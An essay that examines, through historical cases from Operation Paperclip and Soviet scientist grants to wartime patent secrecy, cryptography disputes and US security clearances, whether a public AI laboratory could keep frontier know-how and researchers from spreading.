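Contract length gets little attention in these plans, but it could matter as much as publication. If a laboratory had 3,000 staff, as in the Centre's plan, all on five-year contracts that were never renewed, about 600 people would leave every year. If all the contracts were permanent and 3% of staff left each year, 90 would leave. With CERN's mix, where about a third of the staff are on limited contracts, roughly 270 would leave. A laboratory that published nothing could still lose hundreds of experienced people to AI companies every year. Permanent posts would keep more know-how in the laboratory, but they would cost more to end if it hired badly or the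 field changed.

The Centre's plan has three stages for model weights. The laboratory would publish them at first, so that small firms could build on its work. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved companies in return for funding. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use those models only through its own service. Nobody can recall published weights, so the laboratory would have to recognise the danger before release, when it knows least about what people will do with the model.

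The security tiers depend on a similar forecast. The laboratory's leaders would assign each programme to a tier after a three-month trial period, before most of the research was done. Yet a study of how models work might turn up a much cheaper way to train them, and people at several partner universities could already know about it. Petropoulos and colleagues compare the laboratory to a building where some partners browse the lobby and only the most trusted get keys to the vault. But researchers with the most access would still mix with those who have less, and some of them will eventually take jobs elsewhere.

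Nationality rules control who can enter a laboratory, but not what people do with the knowledge they gained before they were excluded. Chatham House recounts that CERN's council suspended Russia's status as a scientific observer in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russian physicists kept what they had already learned at CERN, which hardly mattered to anyone's security because the subject was particle physics. An AI laboratory would have to consider this risk before admitting a country whose government might change.

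Of the three designs, only the closed one would keep much know-how from spreading, and it would be the hardest to staff. The graded design could work if the dangerous research were a small part of the total and easy to recognise in advance. That may be true of AI tools for cyberattacks, but it is much less true of general methods for training models, which are what companies pay frontier researchers for.

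### Taking safety researchers from the companies

A public laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models, where their work may do the most good. Ho and colleagues raised this concern about an international safety project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Chatham House reports the same concern and adds that researchers who work further from the companies are less able to notice risks there.

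A laboratory devoted to trustworthy AI would appeal most to people who already worry about safety. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that only hundreds of people work on safety and security at the frontier companies. If there were 500 and the laboratory hired 100 of them, the companies would have a fifth fewer people looking for problems but could keep building models almost as fast as before. The race for talent would continue, and the companies would be less cautious.

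A counterargument is that safety researchers might achieve more in public service. They could publish findings that embarrass a company, and the laboratory could fund work with no commercial value, such as shared tests of how reliable models are. Chatham House thinks a public body might also resist economic pressure better than a company. But the researchers would need access to the newest models, which the companies own and have reasons to withhold. They would often learn about problems later than the companies' own staff, which might make the job less attractive to some of them.

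Joint appointments could keep researchers in touch with the companies. A person who spent half the week at OpenAI and half at the laboratory would see new models early, but know-how could leak between companies, as it could in Hammond's joint venture. Lending the laboratory copies of the models for its tests would give thieves another place to steal them from.

The risk depends on the kind of safety work. Chatham House notes that some research on the inner workings of models may not need the latest models. A public laboratory could recruit for this research from universities, as Hammond's jobs programme would, and the companies would keep the staff who test new models before release.

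## Hiring scientists to keep their knowledge from others: the German and Soviet cases

Governments have hired scientists partly to keep others from hiring them. The United States hired German weapons specialists for this reason after 1945, and a group of governments paid Soviet ones after 1991. These cases are closer to what supporters of a public AI laboratory have in mind than Los Alamos and CERN, which hired scientists for what they could produce.

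### German specialists after 1945

Operation Paperclip was a secret programme that brought more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States between 1945 and 1959 to work for the government. It began in July 1945 under the name Overcast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff first wanted the Germans' help with the war against Japan and with postwar military research. As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, keeping them out of Soviet hands became another reason to hire them. Hiring Wernher von Braun's rocket team served both purposes, because it gave the US Army missile builders and denied them to the Soviet Union. Several recruits had belonged to the Nazi Party or the SS. A government trying to employ AI researchers before a rival does might also be tempted to relax its vetting.

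American forces also held some German specialists without giving them any work, to keep them from working for the Soviet Union. In summer 1945, before handing parts of eastern Germany over to Soviet control, they began moving scientists and technicians west, eventually an estimated 1,800. Most went to villages with no laboratories, where they received a small allowance and had to report regularly to the police. An occupying army could impose these conditions in a defeated country, but a democratic government could not impose them on AI researchers at a company such as Google.

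Britain had a similar programme, Operation Surgeon, for German aircraft experts. Officials listed 1,500 people to remove from Germany "whether they like it or not", fearing that they would help the Soviet Union build the world's best long-range bombers. But many of these experts had already offered to work in Commonwealth countries, Sweden, Switzerland or Brazil. They would turn to the Soviet Union only if the Allies stopped them from working in Germany and nobody in the West would hire them. Almost any decent job elsewhere would have been enough to keep them away from the Soviet Union. A government that banned frontier AI training, as MAGIC proposes, would need to offer its researchers other work for the same reason.

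Judged by numbers, the effort to deny German specialists to the Soviet Union failed. Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet troops and police rounded up more than 2,500 specialists in Berlin and the Soviet zone and sent them by train to the Soviet Union with about 4,000 relatives. The Soviet Union took more specialists that morning than Paperclip brought to America in 14 years. Soviet engineers had also been working with Germans in Germany since 1945, which greatly shortened the time they needed to master the V-2 rocket and start producing a copy.

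After 1947, the Soviet Union made very little use of its German rocket specialists, and they had only a marginal influence on its later rockets. They had passed on most of their useful knowledge in about two years. Frontier training methods change faster than rockets did, so a departing AI researcher's knowledge is probably most useful to a new employer in the first months. A public laboratory that took a year to hire someone could miss much of that period.

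Losing scientists can still do lasting damage to an institution. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) reviews research on German and Austrian universities before and after the Second World War. Universities that lost more Jewish scientists to Nazi persecution did not recover for at least half a century, whereas those that lost buildings to bombing had mostly caught up by 1961. This somewhat supports the idea that hiring away a company's researchers would hurt it more than taking some of its equipment. But an AI company can offer replacements very high pay, which a university in Nazi Germany could not.

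### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and many scientists went unpaid. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. In February 1992 the American secretary of state, James Baker, and President Boris Yeltsin announced an International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) to help weapons scientists move to civilian projects (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the center that November, and it began operating in Moscow in 1994.

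The ISTC paid teams of scientists to do civilian research at their own institutes, on subjects such as cancer drugs and reactor safety. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the United States provided 45% of project funding up to 2000, the European Union 35% and Japan 13%, with the rest coming from other countries and private firms. Senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4.

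In 2000, about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects at the ISTC and a sister centre in Kyiv. Estimates of the number of senior weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union ran from 30,000 to 75,000, so these projects reached between 9% and 22% of them. Three-quarters of the participants worked on the projects for four and a half months or less, which would have earned them about $2,000 at most. The project agreements did not allow auditors to track what they did for the rest of the year.

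The donors could not choose freely whom to pay, either. Scientists needed their own government's approval to apply, and the State Department had to rely on that government's word that they had worked on weapons. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the programme could not reach their staff. Reviewers also had to judge whether civilian research might help to make weapons. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same design could carry several warheads.

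By December 2007, the ISTC had committed $785 million to projects with 69,218 participants, according to *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008). That is about $11,000 per person, including equipment and overheads.

Paying people to stay where they were also helped their employers. Congressional investigators found that American money had helped Russia's weapons institutes recruit younger scientists and keep important staff who might otherwise have moved to the West (The Moscow Times, 2011). If a government paid AI company employees to spend part of their time on safety research, it could similarly help the companies keep them. A related problem arose at a US Energy Department programme, where auditors found that officials had overstated the results and paid Russians with no weapons expertise (Lobsenz, *Defense Daily*).

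Russia withdrew from the ISTC once it no longer needed the money. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the withdrawal in August 2010, and a formal diplomatic note followed in July 2011 (Schweitzer 2012, *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center*). Russian officials considered the work finished. The decision also reflected Russian scientists' loss of political influence, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the ISTC moved to Astana, Kazakhstan.

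### Would the scientists have gone?

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to measure whether Western aid had made Russian scientists less likely to work for rogue states. In the winter of 2002–03, interviewers asked 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes about their finances, morale, grants and willingness to work abroad. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, 12% of scientists who had received a Western grant would consider it, compared with 25% of those who had applied without success or never applied. Scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing than the others.

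Ball told her audience that "the programs work", but scientists who win grants differ from those who don't. Able scientists with foreign contacts were more likely to win a Western grant, and they may already have had less need of a job in Iran. But Gerber and Ball also found that scientists who had never applied for foreign grants felt a stronger duty to serve Russia, which might have made them less willing to help a hostile state. If so, comparing grant winners with everyone else could understate the grants' effect. The fairest comparison would be between successful and unsuccessful applicants, but only 12% of the sample, or about 70 people, had applied and failed.

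Grants from Russian foundations made no difference to scientists' willingness to go. This is some evidence against the idea that grant winners were simply more contented or successful, because Russian foundations also chose winners by competition. But Russian grants were usually small, perhaps too small to change anyone's plans.

The sample also left out some of the people who mattered most. The Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let interviewers into its institutes, so the respondents worked at open institutes that combined civilian and military research. Interviewers also replaced 130 of the selected scientists, who were working abroad or somewhere distant, with people who were still at the institutes. In 2004 the researchers surveyed 11 closed biological institutes, but only by letting the institutes' own employees conduct the interviews, and left those answers out of their 2008 article.

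Scientists who say they would consider a job may also not take it. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to try working as traders and handymen. A scientist who wanted to sell also had to find a buyer. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* recounts that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992 and reportedly got no reply. About 300 former employees of the Soviet biological weapons programme had moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and nobody knew how many others had gone to countries of concern.

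Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe "brain drain through training", in which foreign students came to Russian institutes to learn about weapons technology. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Counts of emigrants would not capture this, just as counts of job moves between AI companies would not capture what their employees tell each other informally.

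### What a $500 grant did

The best evidence on whether money kept Soviet scientists in their jobs comes from a programme for basic researchers, most of whom did not work on weapons. In December 1992 the financier George Soros pledged $100 million to support science in the former Soviet Union. His foundation soon gave more than 26,000 scientists $500 each, about a year's pay. Applicants needed at least three articles in approved journals since 1988, and the foundation did not review their work further.

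Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used this rule to compare very similar scientists. For example, a physicist who published two articles in 1992 and an earlier one in 1988 qualified, while one whose earlier article came out in 1987 did not. Many people who qualified never applied, so reaching the threshold raised the chance of getting a grant by only 13 percentage points. Ganguli therefore divided the difference in outcomes at the threshold by 0.13 to estimate the effect of the grant itself. She counted scientists as still in science if they published anything during the period, and as emigrants if they published from a foreign address. Standard errors are in brackets.

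| Effect of a grant | All scientists | Outside Moscow | In Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, 1994–97 | +1.9 (0.3) | +2.0 (0.2) | +1.7 (0.9) |
| Chance of still being in science, 1998–2002 | +41 points (17) | +62 points (29) | −5 points (28) |
| Chance of emigrating, among those still in science | −12 points (7) | +4 points (14) | −32 points (9) |

Scientists just below the threshold published an average of 1.7 articles in 1994–97, and the grant roughly doubled that number. About half of them were still publishing in 1998–2002. The grant raised that share considerably, although the true effect could be anywhere from under 10 percentage points to over 70. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), also finds that grants more than doubled publications for people near the threshold and kept scientists in research.

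The result for emigration is weaker. Only about 10% of the scientists just below the threshold who stayed in science emigrated, so the estimated 32-percentage-point fall in Moscow looks too large to be accurate. Dividing by 0.13 magnifies any error in the original comparison nearly eightfold. The grant may well have discouraged some people in Moscow from leaving, but the study cannot show how many.

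Soros's foundation also gave about 2,000 leading scientists an extra $1,000 each to share among their research teams. These leaders were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate than similar scientists without the extra money. Ganguli attributes this to the grant keeping them productive, which made it easier to find a post abroad later. A public AI laboratory could have the same problem if it gave researchers enough computing power to do impressive work and companies then hired them because of that work.

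### Why AI researchers would be harder to hold

Small sums worked in the former Soviet Union because many scientists had almost nothing else to live on, but AI researchers can get outside offers far above any normal public salary. Ganguli's results suggest that such alternatives matter. In Moscow, which had more private jobs and other sources of research money than the rest of the country, the grant had no clear effect on whether people stayed in science.

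Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, a study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that those who emigrated were younger and more productive than those who stayed. A programme could keep thousands of average AI researchers in public jobs and still lose the few whom companies most want.

Employing frontier AI researchers would also cost far more. The ISTC had allocated $836 million by 2010, after about 16 years. The same sum would pay the 3,000 staff in the Centre for Future Generations' plan for about six months.

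The Soviet programmes would be a better guide if AI researchers had few other jobs to choose from. That could happen if several frontier companies failed at once, or if governments banned large training runs. Researchers who failed the background checks in Harris and Harris's plan could also be in this position if the state project had already absorbed every American company that might otherwise hire them. A government could then offer these people a reasonable salary and interesting civilian work, and many would have good reason to accept instead of moving abroad. Full-time posts would work better than part-time grants like the ISTC's, which left most participants free to work for someone else for more than half the year.

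## Measured effects of secrecy on research

A public laboratory that kept all its researchers could still spread know-how through papers and patents, so it would have to decide what to keep secret. Los Alamos is weak evidence of how much secrecy harms research, because nobody knows how the same research would have gone in the open. Economists have found better evidence in episodes from the two world wars, when secrecy or isolation affected some researchers more than others for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their work.

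### Secret patents in the Second World War

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. The office stopped examining an application once it was under an order, and the inventor could not disclose the invention to anyone without permission, which ruled out selling most products based on it. Inventors could not appeal, and those who disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent.

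Gross (2022) studied these orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The office issued about 11,200 of them, covering roughly one in 25 applications. Any one of four reviewing agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree to release it, which took two to six months. Most orders therefore stayed in force until 30 November 1945, when the office cancelled nearly all of them at once. By the end of that year, fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear inventions.

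Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same class and year, which would suggest that secrecy made inventions more influential.

Gross therefore compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in early 1945 stayed secret for a few months. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret and open patents in the same technical class, and then how that gap changed during the war. A secrecy order delayed patents by about 2.5 years for applications filed in 1940 and 0.8 years for those filed in 1943, with no measurable delay for those filed in 1945.

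Long secrecy reduced follow-on invention, at least for firms outside the government's research effort. Among their secret patents, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. The difference came mainly from citations in patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the secret one, and it later faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas. Firms cited their own secret patents as often as ever, which supports his explanation because they already knew about those inventions.

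Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents and searched for them in the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. This evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

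Many firms left the affected fields. The table shows the percentage-point change in a firm's chance of filing any patent in a field if officials had made all its wartime applications in that field secret instead of almost none. The contracts are from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which funded much of America's wartime research. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Type of firm | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
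|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 (9) | −30 (9) | −25 (9) |
| No OSRD contract | −40 (11) | −38 (10) | −26 (11) |
| OSRD contract | +12 (17) | +9 (19) | +3 (18) |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 (15) | −65 (15) | −40 (16) |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 (14) | −18 (14) | −18 (13) |

Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks most of them did change their research, because small firms reacted more strongly even though large firms find it easier to rely on trade secrets. Firms with OSRD contracts show no clear loss, and their secret patents show no loss of later citations. These firms had a government customer and could ask permission to share an invention with military suppliers.

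The secrecy orders seem to have achieved their purpose. Gross traced 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Words from secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. This test covers only printed text, so it would not have detected leaks such as Klaus Fuchs's reports to Moscow.

The study has other limits. The Patent Office began printing citations on patents only in 1947, so the earliest follow-on inventions are missing, although a separate test using the new words gave similar results. Secrecy orders also took away patent rights and sales, so some of the damage came from lost income and would not occur in a laboratory that paid its researchers a salary. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so invention as a whole may not have suffered much.

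### The collapse of scientific exchange after 1914

The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and Allied scientists boycotted those from Germany and its wartime partners for several years afterwards. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, uses this break to study how much researchers depend on the best work of others. Scientists who cite leading research tend to write important papers, but according to VoxEU this could simply reflect brilliant people citing each other, such as the quantum physicists of the 1920s. The break helps address this problem because the war separated people for reasons unrelated to their talent.

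Citations of recent foreign research fell after 1914, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike. Iaria and his co-authors compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. Those who had relied on foreign research went on to publish fewer papers in top journals, produce less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduce fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. Output fell twice as much among those who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%.

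The main doubt about these estimates is that people who depended on foreign research may also have lost foreign collaborators, visits and equipment during the war, so the estimates probably include more than the effect of missing journals. A closed AI laboratory would also cut off much of that personal contact, so the comparison is more useful for such a laboratory than for a ban on publication alone.

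If such a laboratory hired the best researchers, outsiders would lose access to the work that matters most to them. But frontier companies already keep many of their training methods secret, so moving their staff into government would cut outsiders off from much less than the war did. The public laboratory could still read everything outsiders published, so its own research would suffer less than theirs, at least until they stopped publishing too.

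### Wartime contracts and what came after

American research flourished after heavy government direction during the Second World War. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, examined the inventions that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded during the war. Its contracts helped create clusters of technology firms across the United States, with more new high-tech businesses and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention also shifted permanently towards the technologies that OSRD had funded.

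OSRD had good reason to choose places with strong universities and companies, and some of those places would have grown anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of the contracts from the quality of the places. The contracts were also temporary. After the war most of the secrecy ended, and people could take what they had learned to new employers or start their own companies. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of directing research and then releasing it than about the effects of keeping it secret for decades.

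A large programme of safety research at a public AI laboratory might draw the whole field towards safety for many years. But if the laboratory closed after five years, its former staff could found a cluster of new AI companies that competed for the same people as before.

### When slower progress is the aim

Gross counts missing follow-on inventions as a loss. Someone who wants to slow an AI race might count them as a success, because a company that never hears of a better training method cannot improve on it, so slower diffusion is also slower progress. Planners therefore cannot safely promise to contain know-how without slowing some research, although the experience of OSRD's contractors suggests that work inside a well-funded, closed group can continue at a good pace.

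Secrecy would also hold back outside safety researchers, because the same results are often useful for both safety and capability work. It might also favour the largest companies. Small firms were the most likely to abandon a field after secrecy orders, and Gross notes that established firms can gain when their competitors learn less. With fewer AI start-ups, fewer companies would compete to hire researchers, but more of the know-how would be concentrated in a few large companies.

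A delay of two or three years would be very valuable in AI, if secrecy could achieve it. But wartime inventors had less reason to look for the inventions being kept secret, since many had turned to other work, and patent applications fell by nearly half. AI companies are all looking for better training methods at once, so one of them could rediscover a secret method much sooner.

### Cryptography in the 1970s

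Governments have tried for decades to control research on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. During the Second World War, US officials ordered secrecy for 45% of the cryptography patent applications in Gross's data, a higher share than in any other field except nuclear reactions. Two of these applications did not become patents until 2000.

Between 1970 and 1974, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson of the British code-breaking agency GCHQ developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept both the researchers and the discovery to itself, which is close to what supporters of a public AI laboratory want, and did not make the work public until 1997. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute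 of Technology announced a practical system, RSA, in 1977. Cocks had found essentially the same system in 1973, so government employment and strict secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of about four years.

This academic work alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency responsible for code-breaking. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society for engineers that presenting such research at an international meeting could violate arms export law. The NSA said that Meyer had acted on his own. At a conference that autumn, Hellman took legal advice and presented two students' work himself so that they would not be at risk.

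In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle. It lifted both within months after public protests. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund part of the research of Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, who worried that the agency would then classify his results.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal power to review papers before publication, but accepted a compromise. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers first to the agency, which could ask for changes that authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research. Under the arrangement, cryptographers kept their university jobs and could still publish, and public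 research on codes kept growing.

### The NSA and the AI companies in 2026

The argument returned in 2026, when AI systems began finding weaknesses in widely used codes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

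VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused, but a Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who say that all three did so at the NSA's request, Anthropic from October and Google from November. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency objected to such reports on 8 December, so the request itself is in dispute.

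The companies' own statement mentions no pause. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The separate discoveries are a bad sign for containment, because employing one company's researchers would not have stopped the other company's researchers from making theirs.

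The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT, had objected the day before to slowing this research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, so that people have time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. But she argues that codes become trustworthy by surviving attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though cryptographers made much the same argument in the 1970s. The joint statement cites her with approval. Sam Altman said on a podcast broadcast the next day that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done.

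Her distinction between disclosure and discovery matters for any closed laboratory. Delaying publication of a weakness gives defenders time to prepare before others learn of it, but if the research stops, they may not learn of the weakness until somebody else uses it. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates cover AI in general, so they do not show how close Chinese researchers are to the same discoveries.

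If the reports are right, the NSA restrained research at three of the world's leading AI companies without employing any of the researchers. This is far quicker and cheaper than founding a laboratory, but it does nothing to reduce the bidding for staff. The companies can move their cryptographers to other AI research, and a frustrated researcher can still resign and work abroad. A public laboratory could at least let the work continue in a secure setting.

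The agency is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and give the agency a first look at important results, according to Reuters. Governments often require clearances for company staff who work on government projects, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The government could classify discoveries made by some of the companies' foreign cryptographers and bar those cryptographers from seeing their own work.

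## Clearances, citizenship and the foreign-born workforce

If the US government required clearances for AI research, it would delay nearly everyone it hired and exclude some people entirely. Official statistics give a reasonable idea of the delay. The number excluded is much less certain, because eligibility depends on citizenship and most studies of AI researchers record where people studied rather than their citizenship.

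### How a clearance works

An applicant for an American security clearance needs an agency or contractor to sponsor them for a job that requires one. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign travel and contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Officials reject about 3% of these forms, and each rejected case takes an average of 12.5 days to sort out, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

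Next, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency usually conducts the background investigation. Officials called adjudicators then weigh the results against 13 kinds of concern, including foreign influence, which can arise from close relatives or property abroad. A person who passes stays under automated checks for as long as the clearance lasts.

| Applicants | Top Secret | Secret | Cases counted |
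|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department contractors, October–December 2025 | 141 days | 93 days | Fastest 90% |
| All agencies, January–March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days | Fastest 90% |
| Defence contractors, October–December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days | Fastest 90% |
| Defence contractors, reported in September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All |

Officials gave these figures in March to NISPPAC (2026), a committee where government and contractors discuss security rules. The first row matters most for a national laboratory. A Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret, now takes nearly five months, down from 385 days in early 2018 (ClearanceJobs, 2018). The last row looks worse than the others partly because the government no longer leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs points out that adjudication for Top Secret now takes 126 days, longer than the investigation,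 so hiring more investigators would not solve the problem.

Clearance waits could grow again. The Performance Accountability Council's *Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows pending investigations rising from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the summer, although the council's main report for the same quarter gives only 121,000. Such discrepancies are common, and GAO found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed from seven agencies were unreliable.

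The council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted can start work before the final decision, after a preliminary check that takes around 24 days for the most sensitive posts. However, Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that contractors cannot get temporary clearances for people who are not US citizens. A temporary clearance also gives no access to nuclear secrets unless the holder already has a final Secret clearance. A new government category for AI secrets might have similar limits.

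The head of the Pentagon's hearings office told NISPPAC that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. This figure is weak evidence of how AI researchers would fare, because employers sponsor people they expect to pass, and non-citizens do not normally enter the process.

### How many researchers would be ineligible

The most quoted figure is that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET listed the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two. The lists contained 217 different people, whose backgrounds CSET's staff looked up in CVs, LinkedIn pages and press profiles.

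The count included anyone who was born abroad, went to high school abroad or took any degree abroad. An American with a master's degree from Oxford would count, but someone whose background was unclear would not. Of the 217, 50 came from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan. The list is also a poor match for the people AI companies now compete for. About 74% had worked mainly at universities while publishing these papers, and most were late in their careers or retired by 2022.

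A second group of studies looks at authors at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and assigns each to the country of their first degree. Brookings cites one that found 47% of top AI researchers came from China in 2022 and 18% from the United States. China's share is about twice that in the CSET study, mainly because the NeurIPS study covers researchers worldwide, many of whom live in China. It also includes younger people, since one accepted paper is enough for inclusion. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) uses a figure of nearly 50% to argue that an American AI project might be unable to complete background checks on many of the people it wanted. But the share would be smaller for a project recruiting mostly from American companies.

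The country where researchers took their first degree only roughly indicates where they come from. Ricky Wang, who helped build OpenAI's video generator Sora, grew up in China but counts as American by this measure because he studied at Berkeley. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) used the same kind of data when it traced 675 authors from the 2019 conference to see whether Chinese researchers in the United States were returning to China.

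The best evidence on the few people at the centre of the talent race is the list of 11 researchers Meta named as joining its Superintelligence Lab when it announced the lab in June 2025. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that all 11 were immigrants educated abroad and that seven were born in China. The sample is tiny and comes from one company, but these are the sort of people a public laboratory would have to recruit.

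None of these studies recorded citizenship, and many immigrants become citizens. CSET cites a survey in which about 74% of foreign-born graduates of leading American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship. A citizenship rule would exclude 35% of leading researchers if half the foreign group in CSET's list had become citizens, and 53% if only a quarter had. The rules also vary between kinds of immigrant.

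| Status | Security clearance | Controlled but unclassified technology |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, including naturalised citizens | Eligible, though foreign ties count | No licence needed |
| Permanent resident | Not eligible | Normally no licence needed |
| Visa holder from a partner country | Not eligible | Some technology exempt from licensing |
| Visa holder from China | Not eligible | No comparable exemption |

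A laboratory that did controlled but unclassified work could recruit much more widely than one that required clearances. A permanent resident from Shanghai could join the first without a licence but would be ineligible for the second.

### Wen Ho Lee and the polygraph

Citizenship does not protect a scientist from suspicion. In the 1990s American officials came to believe that China had obtained secrets about the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. Investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who had worked at Los Alamos for about 20 years. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, and that December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret information. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

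Lee had committed a serious breach by copying weapons codes onto an unsecured computer and portable tapes, but prosecutors never charged him with spying. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for how the government had held him. By then, Asian American academic groups had urged Asian scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories.

Congress responded to the espionage scare by requiring polygraph tests for laboratory staff in the most sensitive programmes. In 2003 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, concluded in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. The council gave the example of a workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail, but if they set it so that only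 39 innocent people failed, eight spies would pass.

At the first setting, about 16% of innocent people fail. A public AI laboratory that tested 500 researchers this way would have to investigate, reassign or dismiss about 80 innocent people, and AI companies would gladly hire them. The council warned that agencies could lose skilled staff this way, and that others would leave or stay away for fear of a false result. Later in 2003 the Energy Department proposed cutting the number of people subject to routine tests from as many as 20,000 to about 4,500.

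In September 2000, the former senator Howard Baker and the former congressman Lee Hamilton reported on the disappearance of two hard drives of weapons data at Los Alamos. They found that the investigation into the missing drives and the Wen Ho Lee case had devastated morale and productivity. Staff were afraid of the FBI agents in their offices, and some had borrowed against their homes to pay lawyers. In 2002, a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, found deep distrust between the department's scientists and its security officials.

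Both reviews relied largely on interviews, so they are good evidence of how staff felt but weaker evidence of how many left. AI researchers who disliked the same treatment could leave much more easily than the weapons scientists could.

### Chinese scientists at the national laboratories

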